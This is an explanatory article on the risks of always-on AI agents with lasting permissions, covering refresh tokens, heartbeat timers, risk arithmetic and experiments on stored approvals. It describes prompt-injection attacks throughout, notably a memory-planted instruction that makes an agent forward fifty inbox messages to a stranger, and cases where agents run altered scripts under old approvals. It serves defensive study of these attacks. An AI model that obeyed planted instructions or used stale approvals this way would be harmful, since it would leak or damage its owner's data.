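# Always-on AI agents with standing permissions: does continuous availability raise the risk?

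## What makes an agent always on, and what does it mean for its authority to stand?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as sending an email, editing a file or restarting a server, and ordinary software carries them out. A person can open an agent, give it a task and close it again. A growing number of agents also run without anyone opening them, at night and on weekends, and keep access to their owner's accounts between jobs. Whether this is more dangerous depends on several properties that the phrase "always on" groups together.

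Two email agents with the same model and the same rights over a mailbox may handle any single message identically, even though only one of them can send mail at three in the morning. That agent watches the mailbox day and night. Its owner signed in once, months ago, and the agent has stored what it needs to get back in by itself. It files most messages, answers the routine ones and flags the rest. The other agent does the same work for a person who opens it after breakfast, has it answer ten messages and closes it, at which point it loses its access and keeps no notes.

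The mailbox watcher is an always-on agent, meaning that it can act at any hour without a person starting each task, and that it carries state (notes, history, unfinished work) from one task to the next. The breakfast agent is session-bounded, meaning that a person starts it for a task and that its state and permissions end with the task. We can roughly compare the two by exposure hours, the hours in a year during which an agent can act and its permissions are valid. The mailbox watcher has 8,760, every hour of the year. If the owner of the breakfast agent opens it for half an hour on 250 working days, it has 125. The mailbox watcher therefore has about 70 times as many exposure hours, though its risk is not necessarily 70 times as high.

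### Tokens, and how long they last

Both agents act under delegated authority, which is permission to act in another's name. A mail server checks the agent's credential, a secret or signed token that proves its holder may act. It has no access to what the owner and the agent have agreed. A password is a bad credential to give an agent because it usually allows everything the owner can do until the owner changes it. Many online services offer a way to grant narrower access. The owner signs in on the service's own page and agrees to a list of rights, such as reading and sending mail but not deleting the account. The service then issues an access token, a string of characters that the agent attaches to each request and that often expires within an hour or so.

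An access token that expires after an hour is too short-lived for an agent that works through the night, so the service can also issue a refresh token, a long-lived credential used only to obtain new access tokens. Each time an access token expires, the agent uses the refresh token to get another, without involving the owner. Depending on the service, a refresh token may last for weeks, or until somebody withdraws it. The agent's permission can therefore last much longer than any single access token. The short life of an access token mostly limits what a thief can do with a stolen one.

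Standing permission is permission that stays valid between tasks, whether or not anyone needs it. The term in security texts is "standing privilege". Revocation is the withdrawal of that permission before it expires. The main alternative to standing permission is just-in-time access, where a system grants permission when a task needs it and withdraws it automatically afterwards.

How long a permission lasts is separate from how much it allows. A token that can read one calendar may do little harm even if it stays valid for years, while an administrator's token for a company's servers can do a great deal of harm in its first minute.

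### Running, waking, remembering, being allowed

When people call an agent always on, they may mean that its program keeps running, that something can wake it without a person, that it keeps memory between tasks, or that its permissions stay valid. An agent can have any of these properties without the others.

Continuous running matters least in making an agent always on, since an ordinary chatbot's servers also run all night but do nothing until someone types. An always-on agent can act unattended because a timer or an event such as a new email wakes it. Whether it keeps the earlier conversation when it wakes is a separate design choice. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* compares two kinds of timer in the company's Hermes Agent. A heartbeat sends a prompt into an existing conversation whenever that conversation is idle and the interval has passed, so the model sees everything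 that came before. A scheduled job opens a fresh, isolated session each time it runs, without that history.

Permissions follow yet another clock, which the service on the other end keeps. Shutting a laptop does not make a token expire.

OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that people run on their own machines. Its best-known feature, the heartbeat, is a timer that wakes the agent at intervals to look for work without a user's request. The UNU Campus Computing Centre, part of the United Nations University, presents OpenClaw as a prominent popular example of AI that "runs without being summoned", and puts its following at 247,000 stars on GitHub, which hosts its code.

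As OpenClaw documented it in July 2026, the timer fired every 30 minutes by default, or every hour for users with certain kinds of Anthropic login. Each time, the program sent the model a fixed prompt with instructions to read a checklist file if one existed, follow it strictly, leave old tasks from earlier chats alone, and reply with a set acknowledgement if nothing needed attention. When a reply started or ended with that acknowledgement, the program removed it and discarded the rest if no more than 300 characters remained. A sample checklist had the model look for urgent unread mail every 30 minutes and scan the calendar every two hours.

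Unless the owner set active hours, heartbeats woke the model around the clock, 48 times a day. By default each could last at most ten minutes, so heartbeats alone could occupy the model for up to eight hours a day, though they presumably took far less. Only the small program that keeps time runs continuously.

The silence is sensible design, since nobody wants 48 messages a day reporting nothing, but it makes the agent harder to supervise. To the owner in the morning, a night when the model wrongly dismissed an urgent email looks the same as one when nothing happened. The chat history also hid the heartbeat prompts and bare acknowledgements, although the underlying transcript could still contain them.

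OpenClaw's *Automation* still described a built-in 30-minute heartbeat monitor in October 2026, but by late November OpenClaw was converting existing heartbeats into ordinary scheduled jobs that the owner can edit or delete. These jobs still give a silent reply when nothing needs attention. Heartbeats now differ from other scheduled jobs mostly in their instructions. "Send the sales report at nine" is a task that a person chose in advance, while "See whether anything needs doing" leaves the model to decide whether there is a task at all, and it can miss a necessary task or act when nothing needs doing.

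### Which kind of persistence?

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agents that keep state, makes the most thorough attempt at a definition. It calls an agent always on if its behaviour depends on state it accumulated earlier, beyond the current prompt or task. The agent must keep an identity across sessions or restarts, own durable state that it can change, and be able to use that state in later action. Running time is not a condition, so an agent that runs once a day can qualify, while one that runs continuously but erases its state after every request does not.

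Under this definition, the breakfast agent counts as always on once it keeps notes from one morning to the next, even though it acts only when its owner opens it. That suits the survey, which traces how stale or poisoned records mislead an agent later. But the definition is too broad for a question about unattended hours, because it groups an assistant that can send mail at three in the morning with one that can't. Ding and colleagues acknowledge the difference, writing that the issue for agents that run continuously or on a schedule is when it is appropriate to act at all, while for agents triggered by a session it is whether state from an earlier session still authorizes the next action.

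In their survey, they coded 435 works by which of six properties of stored state each one touches on. Authority, meaning whatever permits a stored item to influence an action, came up least often, in 72 works, or about one in six. Whether an item can be revised came up in 160 works, and where it came from in 153.

The authors call these counts scoping estimates, and the labels are somewhat uncertain (a second coder, working blind on 236 of the works, reached an agreement of 0.74). Still, most of the search rounds looked for work on governance, so the search probably didn't make authority look rarer than it is. The choice of literature is a better reason for caution, because it covers research on AI agents and their memory and largely leaves out the much older practice of managing access to computers. The count suggests that people who build agent memory seldom ask what entitles a memory to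 trigger an action, but this doesn't mean nobody knows how to manage permissions.

Ding and colleagues also consider the charitable explanation that many agents serve one trusting user and hold disposable state, so finer authorization would add overhead without reducing risk. They reply that their complaint applies only where state is both retained and consequential, and that this is common because working systems store credentials and permissions along with preferences. This seems right for the mailbox watcher, which keeps a consequential refresh token as well as disposable notes on its owner's writing style.

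One of their examples is a cached credential that grants access long after the user meant it to lapse. This is a case of residual authority, an earlier approval that still works after the situation that justified it has changed. Suppose the owner lets the agent pay a supplier's invoices during a renovation, and the renovation ends. The permission has not expired and nobody has revoked it, so a check for either would find nothing wrong.

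Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, separate durable authority from the other things that can persist in an agent: conversation context, memory of past episodes, a task record that lets work resume, and learned skills. They argue that none of these can substitute for another. They also treat delegated authority and persistence over time as independent dimensions. Authority runs from recommending an action, through reversible action under approval, to changing things directly. Persistence runs from a single response to obligations that recur across tasks. A standing permission can be placed on both scales, according to how much it allows and how long it lasts. Wiping the mailbox watcher's memory every night, for example, would leave its refresh token working.

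If one sets memory aside and keeps only running and permission, four arrangements are possible.

| | Permission stands between tasks | Permission ends with the task |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent runs continuously, or wakes at any hour** | The mailbox watcher with its stored refresh token | An agent that watches a public status page all night and must obtain a one-hour credential before it touches a server |
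| **Agent runs only when a person starts it** | A coding assistant that a developer opens twice a week, whose token for the company's code stays valid in between | The breakfast agent that answers ten messages |

The coding assistant is the easiest of these to overlook. It is idle most of the week, so it has few exposure hours, but anyone who copies its token can use it while the assistant is idle, unless the service ties the token to one machine or program. The status-page agent can run all night without standing permission, but only because the page is public. An agent that watches a private mailbox needs at least standing permission to read it.

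An agent can have standing permission to read messages without having standing permission to send them. OpenClaw's August 2026 release notes, *v2026.8.1*, describe a mail watcher that works this way. New mail wakes a restricted reader agent that cannot send or modify messages. The owner has to list the permitted senders, which also reduces the opportunity for prompt injection, where someone plants text in what an agent reads so that the agent follows it as an instruction. The watcher is off by default.

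### What current products keep

OpenClaw's *Standing orders* explains how an owner can grant an agent "permanent operating authority" over a defined programme of work, such as sorting the inbox at eight every weekday morning. The owner writes down what the agent may do, what triggers it, what needs sign-off and when it should stop and ask. In a sample order for social media, the owner reviews every post for the first 30 days, and the agent has standing approval after that.

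These orders are text in a file that the program loads into every session. The mail server never receives them. If an order forbids sending reports to outsiders and the model misreads it, a credential that allows mail to anyone will let the report go out. The order and the credential each grant authority, and the credential often grants more.

OpenClaw limits what some scheduled jobs keep. Under the August release, a new or reauthorized job that runs on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can keep across restarts the app permissions and eligible tools it had when its owner created it. The job cannot add to these by itself. At each run, OpenClaw checks them against current accounts, policy and approvals, and leaves out any tool that needs a person present to approve its use.

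An approval can last as long as the job it covers. OpenClaw's *Automation schedules* describes, as of early December 2026, watchers that keep a command running and wake the agent when certain lines appear in its output. If the owner's settings require approval, OpenClaw tells the owner when asking for it that the watcher will continue after the conversation and restart itself until someone disables or deletes it. One approval then covers the saved command and file paths for the watcher's lifetime. OpenClaw rechecks the underlying authority before each start of a watcher that runs in an isolated container, and a revoked grant stops it. But the approval still leaves residual authority, because it does not freeze the files at those paths. A script the owner approved in December could do something different in March under the same approval.

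Anthropic's product Claude Tag, which was in public beta in July 2026, puts the model Claude into a team's chat channels. Anthropic's *Set up routines* defines a routine as standing work that runs on a schedule, such as watching a channel or posting status updates. Anthropic states that a routine uses the channel's connections "with the same permissions as a typed request". So a job that posts one line per ticket at nine every weekday has the same permissions as a request that a colleague types into the channel and waits to see answered.

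Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also runs tasks that nobody starts by hand. In Anthropic's examples, a schedule, a GitHub event or a call from another program starts the agent, which then comments on each new pull request (a proposed change to the code), checks a new deployment for errors, or looks weekly for documentation that no longer matches the code. Much of the output is a proposal that a person reviews. But an agent that has to comment on every new pull request needs some access to the code at whatever hour a developer opens one.

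## When does more time with live permissions multiply risk, and when does it not?

The mailbox watcher has about 70 times the exposure hours of the breakfast agent. It is also about 70 times as risky for some hazards, but the two agents are almost equally exposed to others. A small calculation helps distinguish the two kinds of hazard.

### Expected events in a year

Call a trigger anything that would lead an agent into a harmful action. It may be hostile, such as an email with planted instructions, or innocent, such as a false alarm that prompts an agent to restart a healthy server. Sometimes a person or a program examines the particular action before it takes effect, which is a fresh check. Otherwise the action goes ahead on a permission that someone gave earlier. Then:

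expected harmful events per year = triggers per hour × share that run without a fresh check × exposure hours

The result is the expected number of events, which can exceed one, so it isn't a probability. If triggers arrive independently and at a steady rate, the probability of at least one event is 1 − e^(−expected events), where e is about 2.718. If we divide the year into T short steps, each with a small chance h of harm, the chance of getting through all of them unharmed is (1 − h)^T. As the steps get shorter, this approaches e^(−hT), where hT is the expected number of events.

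Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, use the stepwise version for an agent that takes T consequential actions before anyone reviews its work. They write that doubling T more than doubles the chance of a harmful action when the hazard per action, h, is small, but their formula gives slightly less than double. At h = 0.004, a value from their simulation, the chance is 4.7% over 12 actions and 9.2% over 24. So time alone raises risk at most in proportion, and any steeper rise must have another cause.

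Here is an example with invented numbers. Triggers occur at a rate of 0.0002 per hour, or about one every seven months, and half of them pass without a fresh check and cause harm. An always-on agent has 8,760 exposure hours a year, which gives 0.876 expected harmful events and a 58% chance of at least one. A session-bounded agent used for two hours on each of 250 working days has 500 exposure hours, which gives 0.05 expected events and a 4.9% chance of at least one. The always-on agent has 17.5 times the expected events because it has 17.5 times the exposure hours.

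### Triggers that pass and triggers that wait

This calculation assumes that triggers that occur while the agent is off are harmless, which is true only if they are gone by the time someone opens the agent.

On 31 March 2026 an attacker used a maintainer's stolen account to publish poisoned versions of axios, a JavaScript library with as many as 100 million downloads a week. Solar Designer (2026), in *Axios Supply-Chain Attack*, relays the maintainer's timeline: the first poisoned version appeared on npm, the registry that distributes the library, at 00:21 UTC, and both were gone by 03:15. The malware ran on installation without any action by the user, according to Cisco Talos' *Axios npm supply chain incident* (2026). In Berlin those three hours ended at a quarter past five in the morning. A coding agent that updated its libraries overnight could have installed the malware, while one that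 a developer opened at nine would have found only clean versions. (In Tokyo the same window fell between 9:21 and 12:15, in the middle of the working morning, so which hours an agent keeps can matter as much as how many.)

A hostile email is inert until an agent reads it, but it stays in the inbox, so an agent started in the morning still encounters one sent overnight. In *Your Mailbox Is Mine*, Wu, Nan and colleagues (2025) tested email agents against an attacker who knows only the victim's address and can only send mail. They hijacked all 63 applications they tested, and the first success took fewer than two attempts on average. Innocent triggers can also wait, since a duplicate invoice or an outdated line in a checklist misleads the agent whenever the agent reads it.

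Suppose 80% of triggers remain until the agent's next session. The session-bounded agent then encounters a full year's worth of those, plus any others that occur during its 500 hours, which is equivalent to 0.8 × 8,760 + 0.2 × 500 = 7,108 hours of triggers. Its expected number of events rises to 0.711, with a 51% chance of at least one. The always-on agent's expected number is now only about 1.2 times as high, down from 17.5 times.

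| Share of triggers that wait | Hours' worth of triggers the session-bounded agent meets | Its expected events | Its chance of at least one | Always-on agent's expected events, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 0.050 | 4.9% | 17.5 |
| 10% | 1,326 | 0.133 | 12% | 6.6 |
| 50% | 4,630 | 0.463 | 37% | 1.9 |
| 80% | 7,108 | 0.711 | 51% | 1.2 |

Limiting an agent's hours therefore works well against triggers that pass while it is off, but poorly against those that wait until it runs again. Even a modest share of waiting triggers removes much of the benefit, and shortening the sessions doesn't restore it. If 80% of triggers wait, running continuously multiplies risk by at most 1.25 (one divided by 0.8) compared with running for limited hours, however few, provided the limited agent works through its whole backlog. An agent that answers only ten of fifty messages will leave some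 hostile ones unread, but it is safer because it does less work.

Many triggers lie in between. A two-hour session meets a trigger that lasts 2.9 hours, like the axios release, if the trigger appears during the session or in the 2.9 hours before it. That gives each session a window of 4.9 hours and the 250 sessions a total of 1,225 hours, so the always-on agent meets about seven times as many of these triggers as the agent that runs only in sessions.

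A time limit can still help against waiting triggers if the agent then handles them while someone is watching. If the owner's presence cuts the share of unchecked actions from 50% to 20%, again an invented figure, the session-bounded agent's expected events fall from 0.711 to 0.284, and the always-on agent again has about three times as many. But this gain comes from supervision, so the owner of an always-on agent could get much of it by having the agent hold risky actions until morning.

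If an agent keeps its memory between sessions, a malicious instruction can take effect long after it arrives. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) describes a fictional case in which someone in a group chat asks an agent to install a "morning news" skill. Three weeks later, when the owner asks for a tax summary, the agent also forwards the last fifty messages in the inbox to a stranger. This is a position paper and reports no measured success rates. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) tests a similar attack over four separate sessions. The agent saves a malicious instruction to its memory in the first session, two harmless sessions follow, and the fourth triggers the instruction, long after the agent has lost the original conversation. Ending a session removes such an instruction only if the agent's memory is erased too.

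Time limits on the permission itself are most useful against stolen credentials. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, the annual review by Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, reports that attackers are collecting long-lived access tokens and using them to get into companies' online services. A thief can use a token for as long as it is valid, which for the twice-a-week coding assistant could be all 8,760 hours of the year. *Nowhere, man* (2026), a review of 661 incidents by the security company Sophos, notes that intruders may use a credential long after it was stolen, and a token that had expired by then would be of little use to them.

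### Failures per demand and failures per hour

Safety engineers also have to decide what to count. IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic safety systems, distinguishes equipment that acts when called upon from equipment that acts all the time. According to the explanation reproduced in Omron's *What Is A Mode Of Operation?* (2025), an on-demand safety function has no influence on the machinery until there is a demand for it. An example is a valve that opens when the pressure in a drum gets too high. A continuous function keeps the process safe as part of normal operation, as the computers in a fly-by-wire aircraft do.

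Engineers rate a safety system differently depending on how often it is needed. According to Intertek (2026), a testing company, they use the average probability of a dangerous failure on demand if demands come no more than once a year, and the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour if demands are more frequent or operation is continuous. The standard sets four levels of stringency on each scale. Level 2, for example, allows a dangerous failure in between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 demands, or between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 1 million hours. The scales roughly match at one demand a year, because failing 1 in 100 demands then means one failure in 100 years, or about 1.1 per million hours.

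Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions*, show why it matters whether failures are measured per demand or per hour under IEC 61511, the related standard for process plants. The rate of hazardous events is the demand rate times the probability of failure on each demand under the first measure, and the number of failures per hour under the second. In their case study of a pressure valve, raising the demand rate from two a year to twenty tightens the tolerable failure probability from 1 in 200 to 1 in 2,000, which moves the valve from safety integrity level 2 to level 3. The tolerable number of failures per hour stays the same.

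For an email agent, the natural demand is a message. If 20,000 messages arrive in a year, an agent that reads them all faces 20,000 demands, whether it runs around the clock or for 500 hours. A rate per message suits this agent, and a rate per hour would be badly misleading. In the example where 80% of triggers wait, the session-bounded agent has 0.711 events in 500 hours and the always-on agent has 0.876 in 8,760. The session-bounded agent's hourly rate is 14 times as high, but only because it gets through a year's hostile mail in fewer hours. Failures per hour are a better measure for an agent that watches live prices or installs whatever software is current, since what it encounters depends on when it is running.

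Some research on agents already counts this way. *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (2026) borrows the cohort design that epidemiologists use to study strokes, but measures follow-up in units of work instead of years. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) goes further and records whether an agent encountered the hazard. Agents read the injection in 53.4% of the 33,814 runs where one was planted. The harmful behaviour followed in 20.4% of the runs where they read it and 0.2% of those where they did not. An agent that sits idle overnight and reads nothing is not exposed to an injection during that time.

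A program that fails on a given input will fail on it every time, so the randomness in its failures comes from which inputs arrive. Language models are less consistent, though their failures also depend heavily on what they read. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling*, a book chapter on applying the standard to software, treats the chance of failure per demand as constant, on the assumption that the software starts afresh between demands. A session-bounded agent with no memory meets that assumption, but an always-on agent carries over notes and approvals. Its thousandth message may therefore be riskier than its first, and multiplying one measured failure rate by the number of messages could understate the total risk.

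### How long the damage runs

Counting events leaves out how bad they are. A simple way to include it is:

expected loss = expected events × (damage done at once + damage per hour × hours until someone stops it)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each event causes $1,000 of damage immediately and $500 more for each hour it continues, and that a person at work takes half an hour to notice it. An event in a supervised session then costs $1,250. If the always-on agent's owner monitors it only from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. on weekdays, an event that starts at a random time lasts about 14 hours on average and costs about $8,100. One that starts just after 6 p.m. on a Friday costs over $32,000.

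Unattended hours can greatly raise expected loss even when they add few events. If 80% of triggers wait until the agent is next running, an always-on agent has only 1.2 times as many events as one that runs only during attended hours, but its expected loss is about eight times as high, roughly $7,100 a year compared with $890.

The best figures on how long problems go unnoticed concern human intruders in company networks. Sophos found a median of three days between the start of an attack and its detection. The median was two days for customers who pay Sophos to monitor their systems and five for those who called for help afterwards, though the two groups may differ in other ways. Kutscher gives a median of 14 days for Mandiant's 2025 investigations, up from 11, and 122 days for espionage. An owner might find an agent's mistake sooner, because intruders hide and agents usually don't. Even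 so, 14 hours is not a pessimistic assumption, especially for an agent designed to stay silent unless it detects something that needs attention.

Intruders also choose when to attack. Sophos found that 88.1% of ransomware deployments came outside business hours. If business hours run from eight to six on weekdays, nights and weekends make up 70% of the week, so the hourly rate of deployments was about three times as high then as during business hours. If short-lived triggers followed the same timing, an agent that ran only in business hours would be on for 30% of the week but would meet 12% of them. An always-on agent would meet 8.4 times as many while running for 3.4 times as many hours.

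Fewer people are watching then, too. In a survey of 1,500 IT and security professionals for Semperis' *Ransomware Holiday Risk Report*, 78% of those with a security operations centre cut its staff by half or more on weekends and holidays. The main reason was employees' work-life balance, according to *Thought for the week* from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Semperis and Sophos both sell protection against such attacks, so they benefit from alarming figures.

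Some harm happens too quickly for faster detection to limit it. CrowdStrike (2026), another security company, reports that criminals take 29 minutes on average to spread from their first foothold to another system, and that the fastest case took 27 seconds. A person at the next desk could hardly respond in 27 seconds, and couldn't recall a bank transfer that is final when the agent sends it. If all the damage happens at once, the loss doesn't depend on the hours until detection, and the ratio of losses again equals the ratio of events. The useful control is then a check before the action, or a permission that doesn't cover it. Nagaraj and Lee prove a version of this for irreversible harm, assuming that review cannot intercept the action.

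They also give a reason to distrust formulas that multiply averages, including those here. A single attack can make harmful actions more likely, hide them from whoever would reverse them and widen their reach. In their simulated financial agent, with illustrative numbers, an attack raises the chance of a harmful action at each step from 0.004 to 0.18, cuts the recoverable share of damage from 85% to 25% and multiplies the reach by 2.5. Multiplying the average of each factor gives an expected loss of $838 per session, but the simulated loss is $1,775. Attacks occur in only 3% of sessions but account for 98% of the worst 1%. Running time also matters less once such an attack is under way. At 0.18 per step, the chance of at least one harmful action reaches 91% after 12 steps, so stopping the agent then avoids very little of that risk.

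### One fault, many agents

If a thousand owners run agents that fail independently, the number of failures each month is fairly steady. If the agents share a model or a software library, the expected number of failures is the same, but the worst night is far worse because one fault can affect all of them at once.

Nagaraj and Lee simulate 256 agents and calculate the reserve needed to cover all but the worst 1% of outcomes. The reserve is $153 per agent if the agents are independent, but about five times as much, $782, if they share one model, because their large losses then coincide. The amounts are again illustrative, and a real fleet would fall between these two extremes.

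Limiting agents' hours helps against temporary faults. If 256 agents each run 500 hours a year at staggered times, a brief fault affects about 15 of them, compared with all 256 if they were always on. If they all run during the same hours, it affects either all of them or none. But a fault that lasts until someone repairs it, such as a bad model update, eventually affects every agent that uses the model.

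The axios release was a brief fault of this kind, but it still spread widely. A tool from the security firm StepSecurity detected suspicious outgoing connections in over 12,000 projects, according to Tenable's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Axios npm Supply Chain Attack*. UNU's *When Trust Becomes a Weapon* (2026) notes that automated pipelines that installed the library during those hours were as exposed as developers. A coding agent with a nightly update job would behave much like one of these pipelines.

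### When the agent is absent

Turning off an agent whose job is to prevent harm can increase risk, so the assumption so far that off hours are safe doesn't hold for it. For example, an agent that isolates infected computers can't respond to ransomware overnight if someone turns it off when the office closes, and according to Sophos, most ransomware arrives outside office hours.

IEC 61508 defines the average probability of failure on demand as mean unavailability, the share of time in which the equipment could not do its job if called upon. A guard that runs 500 hours a year is unavailable 94% of the time. The standard's least strict level requires less than 10%, so no improvement in the model could make such a guard meet it. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* objects that being unavailable is different from being available and doing the wrong thing.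 That distinction is useful for agents because longer hours reduce unavailability but also give the agent more opportunities to act wrongly.

Whether running around the clock is worthwhile depends on the agent's job. In the original example, where all triggers pass, it adds about $7,000 a year in expected losses from the agent's own mishaps, using the invented costs above. Suppose an attack comes once in every 50,000 extra hours and the agent would stop 40% of such attacks. It would then prevent 0.066 attacks a year, and the longer hours would pay for themselves if an attack costs more than about $107,000. A ransomware attack on a company might well cost that much. For the mailbox watcher, being off at night mostly means that some messages wait until morning. An owner who worries about the few urgent ones could let the agent read messages and raise an alarm at night without letting it send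 any.

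## What do experiments show about lasting permissions and unattended running?

The calculations so far used an invented figure for the share of triggers that run without a fresh check. In *When Consent Outlives Context*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how that share grows as an owner's approvals accumulate. They ran the same attacks with and without earlier approvals in force, keeping the model, task and planted instructions constant. This isolates the effect of standing permission, one of the four properties that "always on" can refer to. The evidence on the other three (running continuously, waking without a person and keeping memory) is weaker because most experiments change several of them at once.

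### What an agent stores when its owner clicks "always allow"

Coding agents usually ask before they do something risky, such as running a command that changes files, and many offer to remember the answer. Zhang and colleagues read the source code of eight agents (Codex, Gemini CLI, Goose, OpenCode, Cline, Continue, OpenHands and Aider) to find out what each one stores. They then checked their reading by replaying slightly altered actions against each agent's permission system.

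Codex, Gemini CLI, Goose and OpenCode turn an approval into a rule that lets later actions through, and some of these rules are much broader than others. If the owner approves "chmod 644 note.txt", a command that changes who may read one file, OpenCode stores that exact command and Codex stores the words it begins with. Gemini CLI stores only "chmod", so it will later change the permissions of any file without asking. Goose stores only that the owner allowed its shell tool, which can run any command.

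To see how fast such rules add up, the researchers collected approvals from ordinary command-line tasks. They then measured what share of later actions passed without a prompt, counting only actions that would have needed approval from a new user. With Goose, all of them passed after a single task. With Gemini CLI, 12% passed after one task, 44% after two and 84% after 64. Codex reached only 12% after 64 tasks and OpenCode 11%, although OpenCode's rules are narrower as written. The share that passes therefore depends on how often the owner's later work repeats earlier work, as well as on the wording of the rule.

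### The same attack with and without earlier approvals

The main experiment uses AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, chat and office tasks in which something the agent reads contains a planted instruction. Zhang and colleagues ran 508 such cases on models from six families. Before each attack, they assumed that the agent had already completed between 0 and 64 harmless tasks and that the owner had approved whatever those tasks needed. These approvals were broad, like Goose's, so an owner who let the agent send one email had let it send any email.

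The agent could always do what its current task required. If it tried to change anything else without a stored approval, the test blocked the action and notified the model. The researchers chose the earlier tasks without looking at which permissions the attack would need, so any overlap in permissions was accidental.

They split the result into three parts:

attack success = attempt × silent execution × success

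Attempt is the share of cases in which the model tries the harmful action. Silent execution is the share of those attempts that go ahead without anyone's renewed approval. Success is the share of executed attempts that achieve what the attacker wanted. For GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, the figures were:

| Earlier tasks | Attempt | Silent execution | Success | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
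| 0 | 36.8% | 0% | – | 0% |
| 1 | 39.3% | 17.3% | 78.0% | 5.3% |
| 4 | 39.7% | 47.5% | 72.1% | 13.6% |
| 16 | 39.9% | 85.7% | 67.8% | 23.2% |
| 64 | 40.8% | 99.5% | 68.7% | 27.9% |

In the last row, the attack success rate is 0.408 × 0.995 × 0.687 = 0.279. Out of 1,000 attacks, the model tries to carry out 408, stored approvals let 406 through, and 279 succeed. With no approval history, the model tries almost as many, but the check blocks them all. The model cannot see the list of approvals, so a longer list should have little effect on its behavior.

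Attempts did not rise systematically in the other families either. For Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite they fell from 90% to 48%, perhaps because a blocked action changes what the model does next. Zhang and colleagues draw no further conclusion from the drop. Silent execution rose from zero to 98–100% in all six families. After 64 tasks, attack success was 35% for Gemini, 28% for GPT-4.1, 24% for Qwen3-14B and 11% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

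It stayed near zero for Llama-3.3-70B (0.4%) and Claude Sonnet 5 (0%). Llama attempted the harmful action in about 3% of cases and Claude in one case at each length of history. By the end, stored approvals let those few attempts through, so the only protection left was that the models rarely attempted the action.

Attack success against GPT-4.1 had reached about half its final level by the fourth task. The experiment counted tasks rather than time, which matters for the comparison with exposure hours. An agent that does ten tasks a day would reach 64 in a week. A coding assistant opened twice a week, for four tasks each time, would take eight weeks but run for very few hours. This risk grows with use, even if the agent is off at night, but levels off after 64 tasks because almost everything already passes by then.

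The starting figure is zero by design, because the harmful action always lies outside the current task and the test blocks every such action, as if the owner refused every request. Real owners are less careful. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic figures showing that new users turn on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in over 40%. Stored approvals add little risk for these owners, since the check was already off. The 11–35% is therefore the added risk for an owner who would always refuse, and it would be smaller for most owners.

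### Narrower approvals, and approvals that end with the task

Zhang and colleagues then fixed the history at 64 tasks and changed only what each earlier approval covered. For the four families that the attacks affected, attack success was:

| What an earlier approval covers | GPT-4.1 | Gemini | Qwen | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any use of the same tool | 27.9% | 35.1% | 23.7% | 11.4% |
| The same tool within a group, such as all addresses at one company | 8.8% | 11.6% | 9.6% | 1.6% |
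| The same tool on the same recipient, file or account | 2.9% | 2.6% | 3.9% | 1.2% |
| What Progent allows for the current task | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0% | 0.8% |
| Only the current task (PAuth) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In a rough comparison of this experiment with the previous one, narrowing the approvals improved safety more than discarding almost all of them. In all four model families, an agent that had kept exact approvals from 64 tasks was safer than one that had kept broad approvals from a single task. The figures were 2.9% and 5.3% for GPT-4.1, 2.6% and 7.2% for Gemini, 1.2% and 4.7% for DeepSeek, and a nearly even 3.9% and 4.2% for Qwen.

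Even with exact approvals, a few attempts still succeed because each approval remains valid after its task is over, like the permission to pay the supplier after the renovation is finished.

Progent and PAuth are existing systems that check the task as well as the action. Progent has a language model list the permitted actions based on the user's current request, and the researchers used the list as it stood when the task began. PAuth ties permission to the current task. PAuth's result of zero follows from how the test cases are built, since the harmful action is never part of what the user asked for. An attack that misused an action the task requires, such as by altering the text of an email to the right person, could still get through. The researchers tested only PAuth's rule about tasks, not its further checks on where the details of an action come from.

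The drawback of PAuth's protection is that the agent must ask again whenever a later task needs the same action. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively turns a long-lived agent back into one that gets permission task by task, but they don't count the extra requests. The mailbox watcher would have to wait for its owner before sending each routine reply at night, unless an automatic system could issue the permission.

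In the research they surveyed, Ding and colleagues found many mechanisms for granting and checking permission, but almost none for withdrawing it dynamically or letting it expire.

### Three products, live

Recent, strong models can also fail. *AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, running in OpenClaw, failed in 45–69% of the researchers' own attacks. The researchers kept only attacks that had already worked on another model or were at least well formed enough to try on it, so these rates run high. The same paper reports that the two models fall for no more than 1% of AgentDojo's attacks. Stored approvals would add almost no risk if a model attempted harmful actions that rarely, but the 1% score probably reflects the age of the benchmark as much as the strength of the models.

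Some attacks don't need to fool the model. Zhang and colleagues tested 55 cases on Codex, Gemini CLI and Goose, using the products' own approval systems. In each case, the approved action stayed the same while something it depended on changed.

In one case with Goose, the user had the agent run a script that came with the task and chose "always allow". Someone then altered the script so that it also created a harmless marker file, standing in for real damage. When Goose next did the same task, it ran the altered script without asking, in all five repetitions. Without the stored approval, it asked first and the experimenters refused. The model did just what the user wanted, so more suspicion of planted instructions might not have helped.

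Stored approvals raised attack success by an average of 24.9 percentage points across the three products. Goose, which had the broadest rules, was affected in four of the five types of case and Gemini CLI in three, while Codex showed only limited increases. Attack success rose most when the contents of an approved script had changed, by 90 points for Goose, 60 for Gemini CLI and 30 for Codex. There were only two cases of that type, too few for a reliable rate.

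For the live test, the experimenters picked earlier tasks that would produce the approval they needed, which they had not done with AgentDojo. The test therefore shows that the attack works on shipped products, but it is weaker evidence of how often an owner would encounter it. It also confirms the worry about OpenClaw's watchers, where one approval covers a script that may later change.

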